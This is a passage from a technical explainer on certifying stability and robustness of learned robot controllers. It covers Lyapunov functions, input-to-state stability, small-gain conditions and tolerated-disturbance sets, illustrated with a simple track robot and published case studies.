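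The proof assumes that known, smooth equations describe the arm exactly and that the controller receives the true angles and velocities. It doesn't cover an unknown object in the gripper or a delayed measurement. It also excludes a tiny region around the equilibrium, extending a millionth of a unit in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, but they don't show that an arm starting in the box stays there. As with the square above, convergence is certain only from a set of the form V < c that fits inside the box, and this set may be much smaller than the box.

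The problem generally gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, but other factors also matter. The same tool handled a ten-dimensional epidemic model without a neural controller in 77 seconds. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), exact verification of neural Lyapunov functions reaches systems of six to twelve dimensions. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 dimensions.

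Other kinds of proof can cover larger regions. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor in about 11 minutes. They proved contraction, which means that any two motions approach each other, by a suitable measure of distance, as long as they and the shortest path between them stay in the region. A drone following a planned flight therefore gets closer to the plan under these conditions. The region covers positions within 10 metres of its centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, with roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. The proof again requires an exact model and the full state, and it doesn't limit the commands. Some simulated flights left the region and came back, but the proof doesn't cover them.

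Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them, because this is easier to verify. A proof then holds for the approximation, and applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) took the same approach with a six-dimensional quadrotor and then ran 10,000 simulations with the original equations. The neural controller succeeded in all 8,078 cases in which a standard linear controller did. These simulations are good evidence that the approximation did little harm there, but they are not part of the proof.

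### What recordings cannot prove

For the many robots that have no usable equations, one can try to fit V to recordings of the robot instead. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) describes a method that needs neither a model nor access to the controller. A network takes the tracking error (the difference between the planned and the actual motion) as input and produces a V that should not rise faster than a small constant ε. The method allows some violations because real data are noisy. Shen calls the result a certificate of input-to-state stability, which would limit the robot's deviation to an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

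Checking V on recorded runs is much weaker than the proofs above. A V that may rise by ε every second can grow without limit, and the check doesn't constrain V between recorded moments or on runs from unrecorded starting points. For example, the track robot stays still when it starts 40 cm from the target, but if all its recorded runs begin within 30 cm, V = x² fits them perfectly and the recordings don't show this failure.

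A flexible enough V can fit the recorded data even when the robot is unstable. With k = 2.5, a short recording contains the positions 1, −1.5 and 2.25 cm. A smooth curve can take the values 3, 2 and 1 at those positions, be zero at the target and stay positive everywhere else. This V falls at every recorded step while the robot moves further away. Restricting V to simple shapes such as x² would expose the problem here, but the only general solution is to check the unrecorded states. A fitted V is still useful as a candidate for such a check. The iron-ball controller, for example, came from data, and the solver checked it afterwards.

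### Robots that never come to rest

A walking robot has no equilibrium that anyone wants, since standing still and lying on the floor both mean that it has stopped walking. Its desired behaviour is a cycle, x*(τ), which repeats with every stride. MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*, an online textbook, defines stability of a cycle, or orbital stability, by the condition

min over τ of ‖x(t) − x*(τ)‖ → 0.

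The minimum is the distance from the robot to the nearest point of the cycle, even if the robot should have reached a different point by now. A walker that stumbles, loses half a second and returns to its gait therefore counts as fully recovered. This criterion is suitable when timing does not matter, but too lenient for a robot that has to keep pace with a conveyor belt.

Engineers can reduce a cycle to an equilibrium by looking at the robot once per step, always at the same point in its stride. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) illustrates this with a wheel that has eight spokes and no rim, and rolls downhill on the spoke ends as if on legs. On a steady slope of 8 degrees, a wheel that starts rolling downhill always approaches a speed of 1.21 radians per second, measured whenever the supporting spoke is vertical. This speed is an equilibrium of the Poincaré map, the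 rule that gives each measurement from the previous one, and engineers can look for a Lyapunov function for that map as before.

Some robots only need to stay within a set of safe states, without settling to a resting point or a cycle. A set of states is forward invariant if a robot in the set is always still in it one step later, which means it never leaves. One example is the 3 cm zone around the track, which the track robot never leaves once inside if k = 0.5 and errors are at most 2 cm. A common way to keep a robot in a safe set is to use a barrier function b, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The robot's motion may reduce b, but only at a rate that goes to zero as b does. If b is the distance to a wall, a suitable rule lets a robot approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away but at only 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, so it never hits the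 wall.

The motionless robot passes this test too, so *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) combines two conditions. The distance to a set of desired states must go to zero, and the robot must never enter a set of forbidden states.

All of these definitions become less useful when disturbances have no upper limit. If the slope under each footstep varies randomly with a normal distribution, every walker will, with probability 1, eventually meet a sequence of slopes that topples it. None is therefore stable under these definitions, even though some walk for days. Byl and Tedrake call this behaviour "metastable", a term from physics, and measure it by the mean time to failure, counted in steps.

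In the simplest case, a walker falls with probability p on each step. Its mean time to failure m is one step plus, if it survives, another m steps, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m and m = 1/p. The full calculation divides the possible states into a fine grid and solves one such equation for each cell. When the slope under the spoked wheel varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel fails about once in 640,000 steps. The starting speed hardly changes the mean time to failure because its effect fades within a few steps. Most failures happen from ordinary speeds, without a gradual slowdown first.

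The average number of steps before a fall can tell apart walking robots that classical stability cannot. Byl and Tedrake compare two unpowered two-legged walkers with different weight distributions, both of which can walk forever down an even slope of 4 degrees. When the slope varies by 0.5 degrees, one takes about 180,000 steps before it falls and the other about 20. These averages apply only to that terrain, and doubling the variation reduces the better walker to a few hundred steps at most. For a given terrain, the average also gives the risk of falling over a set number of steps, which for the better walker is about 0.6% in 1,000 steps at the original variation.

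*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the same measure to walking policies learned by trial and error. The grid becomes unmanageable for robots with many joints, and Byl and Tedrake suggest estimating the mean from the robot's own runs instead, which needs no model.

### Folding a shirt, and seeing only images

A shirt on a table has many equilibria, because it stays where it is whether it is neatly folded or crumpled. Quan's set of desired states is therefore a better starting point for a stability claim than one particular state, since the set can contain every arrangement that counts as folded. Stability then means that the robot reaches the set, leaves the shirt alone once it is folded, and folds it again if someone pulls out a sleeve. Quan treats pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position, and even chess,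 as problems of the same kind.

V is hard to find. The geometric distance between the shirt and a folded one can't serve as V, because a robot that has made a bad fold must first shake the shirt out, which increases the distance. The number of steps the robot still needs does fall by one each time, so some V exists whenever the robot always finishes. But knowing that number for every possible heap requires already knowing that the robot succeeds from all of them. Nobody can calculate V for cloth with the methods that work for a two-joint arm. Convergence also doesn't limit how long the robot may take to fold a shirt.

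Stability is also harder to prove when the policy sees only images. The definitions still apply, because they describe how the state moves, whether or not the policy knows it. But F now includes the step from the robot's position to an image, which depends on the lamps, the wallpaper and everything else in the room, and has no exact equation. A single image may also leave out part of the state. It doesn't show velocity, and Gao and colleagues note that it can leave an object's mass, friction and contact uncertain. The policy then gives the same command in states that look alike but need different commands. It can compensate by remembering earlier images, but its memory becomes part of the state, so V has to cover that too.

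Researchers have made some progress with sensors simpler than cameras, because a few distances are far easier to express in equations than a photograph is. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) certifies a region of attraction for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. One network estimates the state and another controls the quadrotor, so the proof must cover the estimation error as well as the motion.

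### Stability one level at a time

One approach is to claim stability only where it can be shown. For a robot that folds shirts from images, engineers can make two such claims without a model of cloth or cameras. They can often use standard methods to prove that the motor controllers, which bring each joint to a commanded angle, are stable. At the task level, they can describe the task by a few quantities, such as the number of folds left, and show that these improve.

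Stable motor controllers show that the arm goes where the policy sends it, but not that the motion is safe or useful for the task. A claim about task progress, in turn, depends on the arm following the policy's commands. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) points out that stability proofs for learned motion plans assume a "perfect executor", although delays, outside forces and unmodelled mechanics pull real robots off the plan. The paper adds a correction that aims to keep the robot within a set distance of the planned motion. Many commercial robots don't give users access to the motor controllers, so users may be unable to check the perfect-executor assumption directly. The measure of progress can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes every washing motion correctly but may still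 leave the cup dirty.

Separate stability proofs for two parts of a robot also don't prove that the whole robot is stable. Suppose the track robot has a perfect estimator and k = 1.5, which is stable if the robot moves as commanded. Its motor controller counts wheel turns and always settles on exactly the commanded number, but someone has entered the wrong wheel size, so the robot travels 40% further than intended. This raises the effective k to 2.1. If the robot starts 20 cm short of the target, it moves to 22 cm past it, then to 24.2 cm short, and the error keeps growing by 10% with every step.

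## Robustness as a limit on how far a disturbance spreads

Most stability proofs concern a robot that nothing disturbs, or one that recovers from a single push. A learned estimator disturbs the robot at every step, because each estimate is at least slightly wrong. An engineer therefore needs to know how far from its target the robot can end up, given how wrong the estimates can be. The disturbance gain is the factor that relates these two quantities.

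### Input-to-state stability

The mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989. It has since become the dominant idea of stability in nonlinear control, according to Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*. "Input" here means a disturbance. Let E be the largest error that the track robot's estimator makes during a run. The robot is ISS if

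|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(E)

for every start, every sequence of errors and every t. The function β grows with the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ is zero when E is zero, and grows with E. So β limits the temporary effect of a distant start, and γ limits the lasting effect of the errors. Without errors only β remains, and the robot approaches its target from every start.

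Besides estimation error, the disturbance can come from outside the robot or from mistakes in the engineers' model of it. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) puts both into the same term, so a wrong friction value is treated the same way as a gust of wind.

For the track robot, β and γ follow from simple algebra. Since next x = (1 − k)x − ke, each step multiplies the distance by |1 − k| and adds at most kE. Later steps shrink what earlier steps added, so the additions total at most kE(1 + |1 − k| + |1 − k|² + …), which equals kE/(1 − |1 − k|). Hence, for any k between 0 and 2,

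|x(t)| ≤ |1 − k|<sup>t</sup> |x(0)| + kE/(1 − |1 − k|).

The disturbance gain is k/(1 − |1 − k|), so two robots can converge equally fast and still differ in robustness. For both k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, |1 − k| = 0.5, so the undisturbed distance halves at each step. But the gain is 1 for k = 0.5 and 3 for k = 1.5. If the estimator's error is at most 2 cm, the worst lasting deviation is therefore 2 cm in the first case and 6 cm in the second.

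Both limits are exact. With k = 0.5, an estimator that always reads 2 cm too high produces the worst case. With k = 1.5, the worst errors alternate. When the robot is 6 cm short of the target, the estimator reports 8 cm and the robot moves 12 cm, which takes it 6 cm past. The estimator then reports −8 cm, the robot moves 12 cm back, and this repeats forever. A constant error of 2 cm would leave the robot 2 cm from its target with either value of k, so a test with constant errors would reveal no difference between them.

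Reducing k lowers the gain only until k reaches 1. Above 1, the gain rises steeply with k, reaching 19 at k = 1.9. For any k above 0 and up to 1, the gain is exactly 1, because a constant error always shifts the resting place by the size of the error. Reducing k from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore slows the robot without reducing its worst lasting deviation.

A robot can also approach its target from every start when undisturbed and still not be ISS. Suppose the track robot's motor can move it at most 1 cm per step. It eventually reaches the target on a still track, but if the track is a conveyor belt that carries it 2 cm per step away from the target, its distance grows without limit. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives a less obvious example, a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard controller. The arm settles at any fixed target position, but some moving targets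 that stay within a limited range set off a resonance in which the arm's motion grows without limit. To rule out such cases, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function that may rise only when the disturbance is large compared with the state.

### One inequality for physics and software

The ISS bound uses the largest error of the whole run, even if that error happened long ago. Suppose the robot with k = 0.5 is at its target when a single bad image gives an error of 20 cm. The robot moves 10 cm away and then halves its distance at each step. But the ISS bound stays at 20 cm forever. ISS does imply that the robot returns once the disturbances die out, but it gives no explicit rate, as Grüne (2002) points out in *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*. Grüne fixes this by letting the effect of each disturbance fade from the moment it occurs.

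Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend this idea to machines that mix physics and software. They call the property input-output dynamical stability. It requires that, in every possible run and at every step t,

O(ξ(t), ν(t)) ≤ max over s = 0, …, t of [ μ(γ(I(ξ(s), ν(s))), t − s) ] + ρ.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- ξ(t) is the state of the whole system at step t. It can combine a position with a software state, such as whether the last message arrived.
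- ν(t) is the disturbance at step t.
- I is the input cost, which measures the size of a disturbance and is zero when there is none.
- O is the output cost, which measures how far the behaviour departs from what the designers want.
- γ converts the size of a disturbance into a deviation. It increases, and γ(0) = 0.
- μ(r, n) is what remains of a deviation r after n steps. It starts at μ(r, 0) = r and shrinks to zero, and fading for three steps and then four has the same effect as fading for seven.
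- ρ is a constant deviation that the definition allows even without disturbances. In the strict version ρ = 0.

The maximum picks out whichever past disturbance has the largest remaining effect.

Two guarantees follow. The first is that bounded disturbances have bounded effects. If I is at most c for every disturbance, then γ(I) is at most γ(c) at every step, and μ can only reduce it, so O never exceeds γ(c) + ρ.

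Suppose that the disturbances also stop after step T. Each later step then contributes μ(0, t − s), which is zero, and each step up to T contributes at most μ(γ(c), t − T), which goes to zero as t grows. O therefore falls towards ρ or below, so the effect of a temporary disturbance fades.

For a track robot that starts at its target, let I = |e| and O = |x|. The inequality then holds with ρ = 0, μ(r, n) = b<sup>n</sup>r and γ(I) = kI/(b − |1 − k|), for any b the engineer chooses between |1 − k| and 1. With k = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the bound on a disturbance's effect shrinks by a quarter per step, but the limit for persistent errors of 2 cm is 4 cm, twice the true worst case. With b = 0.9, the limit is 2.5 cm, but the bound shrinks by only a tenth per step. Grüne describes this trade-off between gain and speed as typical. For the single 20 cm error, the bound with b = 0.75 starts at 40 cm and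 drops to about 2.25 cm after ten steps, when the ISS bound is still 20 cm.

Rungger and Tabuada analyze a robot that circles eight waypoints spaced one unit apart. It gets its commands by radio and applies a command of zero when a message is lost. The input cost is the size of the noise in sensing and motion, plus 1 for a lost message, and the output cost is the distance from the current waypoint. They assume that the radio never loses two messages in a row. Their inequality then shows that a lost message adds at most 1.4 units to the distance, and that this effect disappears one step later. With b = 0.9, noise adds at most ten times its size, and its effect fades by 10% per step. The grid on which they computed the controller adds a further 0.25 to the bound.

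A conventional stability analysis would have required treating the noise and the radio separately, but the combined guarantee is conservative. With noise of 0.1, its three terms allow a deviation of 2.65 units just after a lost message, more than two waypoints away.

A computer can check this property for purely digital parts. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems*, a poster abstract that Tabuada submitted, reports a check whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of a finite-state model. If the software fails the check, a similar procedure constructs a controller that enforces robustness. This approach suits message handling and switching between operating modes, but not camera images, which have far too many possible values to list in such a model.

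### Errors that grow with distance

So far the estimator's error has had a fixed limit, but many cameras locate nearby objects more accurately than distant ones. Suppose instead that

|e| ≤ c|x| + d.

Here d is the largest error at the target, and c is the rate at which the limit grows with distance. One step then gives

|next x| ≤ |1 − k||x| + k(c|x| + d) = (|1 − k| + kc)|x| + kd.

If |1 − k| + kc is below 1, the effect of the starting distance dies out, and the same sum as before limits the lasting deviation to

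kd/(1 − |1 − k| − kc).

With c = 0.2 and d = 2 cm, the limit is 2.5 cm for k = 0.5 and 15 cm for k = 1.5. The growth in the error accounts for 0.5 cm of the first robot's limit and 9 cm of the second's.

The reason is a second loop, in which an error moves the robot away from its target and the greater distance permits a larger error, which moves the robot further. With k = 1.5 the disturbance gain is 3, so the basic 2 cm error causes a 6 cm deviation. At 6 cm the estimator may err by another 1.2 cm, which adds 3.6 cm to the deviation. The next round adds 2.16 cm, and so on to a total of 15 cm. Each round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, because 0.6 is the product of the gain from error to distance (3) and the gain from distance to error (0.2). For k = 0.5 the product is only 0.2.

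The total is finite exactly when this product is below 1, which is called the small-gain condition. For the track robot, the condition is |1 − k| + kc < 1. With c = 0.4 and k = 1.5, the product is 1.2, and an estimator that always reads 40% too high drives the robot 10% farther away each step, just as the wrong wheel size did. With k = 0.5 and the same c, the condition holds and the robot stays within about 3.3 cm in the long run.

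Mironchenko gives the general theorem for two systems that influence each other. The combined system is ISS if both systems are ISS and a deviation always shrinks by some margin after passing through both gains. Both parts must be ISS, not just stable. In one of Mironchenko's examples, each of two quantities decays to zero when the other is absent, but when they are connected, one grows to infinity in finite time if both start large enough. This happens even though the influence runs in only one direction, because the growing quantity is stable on its own but not ISS with respect to the other. Sontag notes that a one-way chain of ISS parts is always ISS.

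Most robots have more than two interacting parts. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, arrange the gains between all the parts in a matrix. When the gains are constant factors, the matrix must have a spectral radius below 1, so that deviations die out as they pass repeatedly through the network. Engineers can also deliberately lower a gain. Pathak and colleagues add a correction to learned motion plans, pass it through a filter that removes rapid changes, and tune the filter to meet a small-gain condition.

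If d = 0, the limit on the lasting deviation is zero, and the robot reaches its target even if every estimate along the way is wrong. Tabuada used this in 2007 to decide when a controller needs a new measurement, as Mironchenko recounts. An old measurement has an error equal to the distance the robot has moved since it was taken. The controller can keep using it until that error becomes too large compared with the remaining distance to the target.

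### The same condition for a camera

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, apply this reasoning to position estimators trained on images. They assume that the estimator's error is small at the training positions and grows at no more than a fixed rate with distance from the nearest one. They require the product of that rate and the gain from estimation error to the robot's position to be small enough. The robot then stays near the training positions, where the estimator is accurate, and this accuracy in turn keeps the robot near them.

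The argument is circular unless the robot stays in the region where the growth rate holds, so their condition includes the size of that region. Suppose the limit with c = 0.2 and d = 2 cm holds only within 12 cm of the target. With k = 0.5, a robot that starts 12 cm away ends one step at most 8.2 cm away. With k = 1.5, it may end the step 12.6 cm away, where the limit no longer applies.

Small-gain conditions assume that errors always combine in the worst way. They are often considered too cautious for this reason, but Dean and colleagues prove that no weaker condition would guarantee stability for one class of linear control loops. Whenever the condition fails for a loop in this class, some estimator with the permitted growth rate makes the loop unstable.

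They also ran simulations, some with dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. Standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training positions until the estimator failed, while controllers designed with the condition kept it close to them. The vehicle followed simple, known equations of motion, so the experiments isolate the effect of the camera but leave out tyres, slopes and traffic.

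### Who sets the costs

The engineer must choose what O measures, because the inequality does not specify it. If O is zero in every state, every robot satisfies the inequality. Less extreme choices of O also affect the result. Suppose the track robot has to stop on a charging pad that extends 6 cm either side of the target, and O is its distance from the pad. If the robot starts at the target and errors are at most 2 cm, O is always zero for both k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, so the threefold difference in gain has no effect on O.

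This is a fair result if the pad is all that matters, and O records that choice where others can dispute it. The input cost leaves less room for manipulation. A supplier who counts every centimetre of error as 100 gets a gain that is 100 times smaller, but the predicted deviation in centimetres is the same. The supplier also cannot hide a disturbance by giving it a cost of zero, because with ρ = 0 the inequality fails as soon as that disturbance moves the robot. It is easier to cheat, or to make an honest mistake, by leaving a disturbance such as a frozen camera out of the model.

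### Damage that never fades

If a bad estimate makes a robot knock a glass off a table and break it, the glass stays broken after the estimates improve. If O is 1 when the glass is broken and 0 otherwise, no function μ that shrinks to zero can describe the effect of the accident, so the robot isn't input-output dynamically stable with ρ below 1.

Only the guarantee of bounded effects can protect against permanent damage, and it should apply to a quantity that changes before the damage happens. Suppose the glass stands 4 cm past the target. If the robot starts at the target and the errors are at most 2 cm, it can reach the glass with k = 1.5 but not with k = 0.5. Limiting the lasting deviation is not enough, because the robot can also do the damage while approaching the target. If it starts 20 cm short of the target with k = 1.5, it overshoots by 10 cm in its first step, even with a perfect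 estimator. The engineer therefore has to limit the largest deviation at any time, including the part due to the starting position.

Requirements that something must eventually happen cause a different difficulty. "The robot eventually delivers the cup" never becomes false at any particular moment, so it is hard to say what O should be before the cup is delivered. Rungger and Tabuada acknowledge that their definition does not yet cover such requirements. Adding a deadline makes the failure measurable, but missing the deadline is permanent, as breaking a glass is.

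### When nobody knows the bound

All these calculations require a limit on the learned component's error. A test score does not provide one, because the average error can be low even if the error at one position is huge. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show that a guarantee of robustness requires a limit at each point, and that the number of training samples needed for this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, covering the positions along a track takes ten images, but covering a drone camera's three coordinates of position and three of orientation takes a million, and more if the lighting also varies.

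Statistical methods can supply such limits, but only under assumptions. Dean and colleagues estimate the growth rate of the error from the steepest change they observe between nearby samples, plus a margin that depends on how smooth they assume the error to be. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) derives a limit for an estimator that averages the known positions of similar training images. The limit holds with high probability for any one image that has such neighbours, but not necessarily for every image in a run of a thousand. In *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), the error of the learned model has only a probabilistic limit, so the guarantee of the robot's stability is probabilistic too.

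*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the difference between a learned controller and an ideal one as a disturbance. It proves a form of input-to-state stability (ISS) in which the effect of the initial state shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the difference between the controllers is bounded, so anyone applying it must still establish the bound for their actual network.

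Engineers can sometimes impose the limit instead of measuring it. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) starts with a conventional arm controller that is ISS under stated assumptions and uses it to calculate a hard cap on how much a learned policy may add to the controller's commands. The guarantee holds whatever the policy learns within that cap, as long as the assumptions about the conventional controller hold.

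On the track, a conventional sensor might measure the distance to within 1 cm, and the software might let a neural network adjust the reading by at most 1 cm. The total error then never exceeds 2 cm, whatever the network outputs. This method does not work if the camera is the only source of position, because the software then has no reliable reading to compare the network's output with and limit it.

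A known limit can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose the error at each step is independently +2 cm or −2 cm with equal probability. The root-mean-square distance from the target then settles at about 1.2 cm for k = 0.5 and 3.5 cm for k = 1.5, well below the worst cases of 2 cm and 6 cm. An engineer may prefer these figures, but they depend on the errors being independent, and the detector's errors in fog were not.

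Even if no limit on the estimator's error is known, the formula can be used in reverse to find how much error is acceptable. If the robot must end up within 3 cm of its target and c = 0.2, then d, the estimator's error at the target, can be as large as 2.4 cm with k = 0.5, but only 0.4 cm with k = 1.5. The engineer can write the 0.4 cm limit into a contract for the estimator, or choose the smaller k and accept an error six times as large.

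## Robustness as the set of conditions a robot tolerates

The last calculation on the track worked back from the requirement to the largest acceptable error. Engineers can do the same for other disturbances, including ones with no natural size, such as a blocked corridor. The result is the tolerated set, the set of all disturbances under which the requirement still holds. A robot is robust over a domain exactly when the whole domain lies inside this set.

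Suppose the track robot starts at its target and must stay within 3 cm of it. If the estimator's error can change at every step, the robot tolerates errors of up to 3 cm with k = 0.5 and up to 1 cm with k = 1.5. If the error is the same at every step, the limits are 3 cm with k = 0.5 and 2 cm with k = 1.5. To interpret a tolerated set, we therefore also need to know how the disturbance may vary during a run.

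### Listing the deviations

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) define robustness exactly for systems with finitely many states. They model the environment as a set of transitions, each leading from one state to another through an action. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, such as a keystroke that the designers did not expect in that state. The system tolerates a deviation if it still meets the requirement when all the extra transitions are available. Its robustness is the set of all maximal tolerated deviations, meaning those where adding any other feasible transition would break the requirement.

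Robustness is a collection of maximal deviations because there may be no single largest one. Suppose a hospital robot can leave a ward by either of two corridors and must never stand waiting in the doorway. It can tolerate a trolley blocking either corridor, but not trolleys blocking both at once. Each blocked corridor is then a maximal deviation, and merging the two would wrongly imply that the robot tolerates both being blocked together.

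Computing the collection by checking every possible deviation is impractical because a hundred candidate transitions form more than 10<sup>30</sup> sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead add every possible transition at once and mark the states that violate the requirement. They discard any state from which the original environment could still cause a violation. For each group of remaining states, they delete the extra transitions that could lead out of the group, which leaves a tolerated deviation. They then keep only the maximal deviations. The computation still grows exponentially in the worst case, but skipping redundant groups reduced it to under five seconds in every case study.

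One of these case studies is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. The requirement is that a metal part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. In the expected workflow, a nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet the requirement in this environment, so ordinary verification finds no difference between them.

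The Therac-20 and Therac-25 tolerate different deviations. If the nurse selects electron mode, moves back up the screen and changes to X-ray, the Therac-20 is still safe because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no such interlock and can fire before then. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the software model to ignore keystrokes until the flattener is in place, and the corrected Therac-25 model then tolerated exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20.

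This comparison needs no score, because design A is at least as robust as design B if every deviation that B tolerates is contained in one that A tolerates. Some pairs of designs can't be ranked this way, because each tolerates something that the other does not. The definition covers only requirements that something bad never happens, so a radiation machine that never fires would tolerate every deviation, just as the motionless robot on the track tolerates every estimator error.

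### Scoring the set by its size

Nobody can list all the ways in which a camera image might change, so Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, describe a change by one or two numbers and search over those. Their tolerated set is

S = { ε : E[C(f(p<sub>ε</sub>(x)))] < c }.

The input x might be a series of images, and p<sub>ε</sub> changes it by an amount ε. The function f is the whole software pipeline, C is the cost of its output, and E is the average over many inputs. The designer chooses the threshold c. The robustness score is the size of S as a share of the values of ε that the designer considers.

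To find S, they run the software on many inputs for a few values of ε and calculate the average cost at each value. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the average cost at untried values and the uncertainty of each estimate. When ε has more than one dimension, an algorithm uses these estimates to choose the next values to try. Finally, they lay a fine grid over the range of ε and count a grid point as tolerated only if the model gives at least a 90% probability that the average cost there is below c.

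Deglurkar and colleagues applied this to a Boeing system that looks for vehicles on the runway before an aircraft lands. A neural network detects objects in camera images, and a tracker decides which of them are real. The disturbance is a constant added to every pixel, which makes the images brighter or darker. A simple tracker that ignores the network's confidence scores kept the miss rate below 0.45 over 93% of the brightness range, and the false alarm rate below 0.11 over 80%. A more elaborate tracker, which compares the confidence scores with past data, had a slightly lower miss rate in unaltered images (0.204 against 0.217), but it tolerated only 82% of the range for misses and 17% for false alarms. They suggest that once the network's detections get worse, even a tracker that uses confidence scores may be unable to recover.

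Some of the scores are easy to misread. A third tracker had the lowest false alarm rate in unaltered images, 0.032, which is far below the threshold. Its tolerated share for false alarms is still zero because the search, with 11 brightness values and 15 runs at each, could not confirm any value with enough confidence. Two trackers scored about 20% for position even though their position errors in unaltered images were above the threshold, apparently because they passed at other brightness levels. A report of a tolerated set should therefore specify whether the set includes normal conditions.

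The other system drives a car by forecasting how the nearest vehicle will move, then planning a path and refining it. The disturbance is an error in that vehicle's last recorded acceleration and steering rate, so ε has two dimensions. Deglurkar and colleagues tried 35 values of ε for each design, and testing each value took about 15 minutes because it covered 12,452 recorded driving situations. They measured an overall cost, which combines collision risk, progress, lane position and control effort, and a safety cost, which depends only on the smallest distance to another road user. Both costs are relative to those of a car that is given the other vehicle's true future path.

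| What the planner does when the forecast is uncertain | Errors tolerated, overall cost | Errors tolerated, safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Keeps further away (uncertainty within the likeliest forecast) | 0% | 3.6% |
| Keeps further away (uncertainty about which forecast is right) | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Keeps to its lane (either kind of uncertainty) | 100% | 0% |

The lane-keeping planner tolerates either 100% or 0% of the errors considered, depending on which cost is used. The 0% does reflect a real failure here, because the planner's safety cost is about four times the threshold even when the input has no error. The 100% applies only to the range of errors that the researchers chose, and a wider range might have lowered it.

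The shape of the set can be more useful than its size. Several designs, when judged by overall cost, tolerated steering errors in one direction but not the other. Deglurkar and colleagues found that the forecasting network was more accurate for errors in the tolerated direction, perhaps because of a bias in its training data. Those errors also tended to produce forecasts in which the other vehicle stayed out of the way. An engineer could use this asymmetry to decide which driving data to collect next.

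The method treats each pass through the software as open loop, so a plan never affects the next input. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. On the track, the equivalent test would cover only a single step, starting at the target. With k = 1.5, an error of 2 cm moves the robot 3 cm in one step, so the test would give a limit of 2 cm, twice the true limit for errors that vary. With k = 2.5, the test would still give a limit of 1.2 cm, even though the loop is unstable.

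The remedy is to make each trial a complete run in which the robot's actions change what it senses. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for a simulated arm that picks up and places objects. It varies eight parameters, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles, and records whether each attempt succeeds.

### How close a run came to breaking a rule

Recording only success or failure loses information. A robot that passes a person at 51 cm and one that passes at 2 metres both satisfy "stay at least 0.5 m from people", but by very different margins. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, measure this margin for rules written in temporal logic, a notation for rules about time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their robustness degree is the distance from a recorded motion to the nearest motion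 that changes whether the rule is satisfied. It is positive if the recorded motion satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it.

The margin can be calculated from the rule. At each moment, the margin for "at least 0.5 m away" is the distance minus 0.5 m. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

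Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people. It measures its distance from the nearest person every half second and records 1.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.65, 0.9 and 1.3 m. Subtracting 0.5 m from each gives margins of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.8 m, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, 0.15 m. Any run whose distances differ from these by less than 0.15 m at each measurement also satisfies the rule at those moments. If the closest distance had been 0.45 m, the margin would have been −0.05 m.

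The robot may have come closer between measurements. If the distance can change by up to 1 metre per second, it could have dropped from 0.8 m to 0.475 m and risen to 0.65 m within half a second, which would break the rule. With measurements every tenth of a second, the distance could dip at most 0.05 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings. A margin of 0.15 m would then be enough to show that the robot obeyed the rule throughout. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions of this kind.

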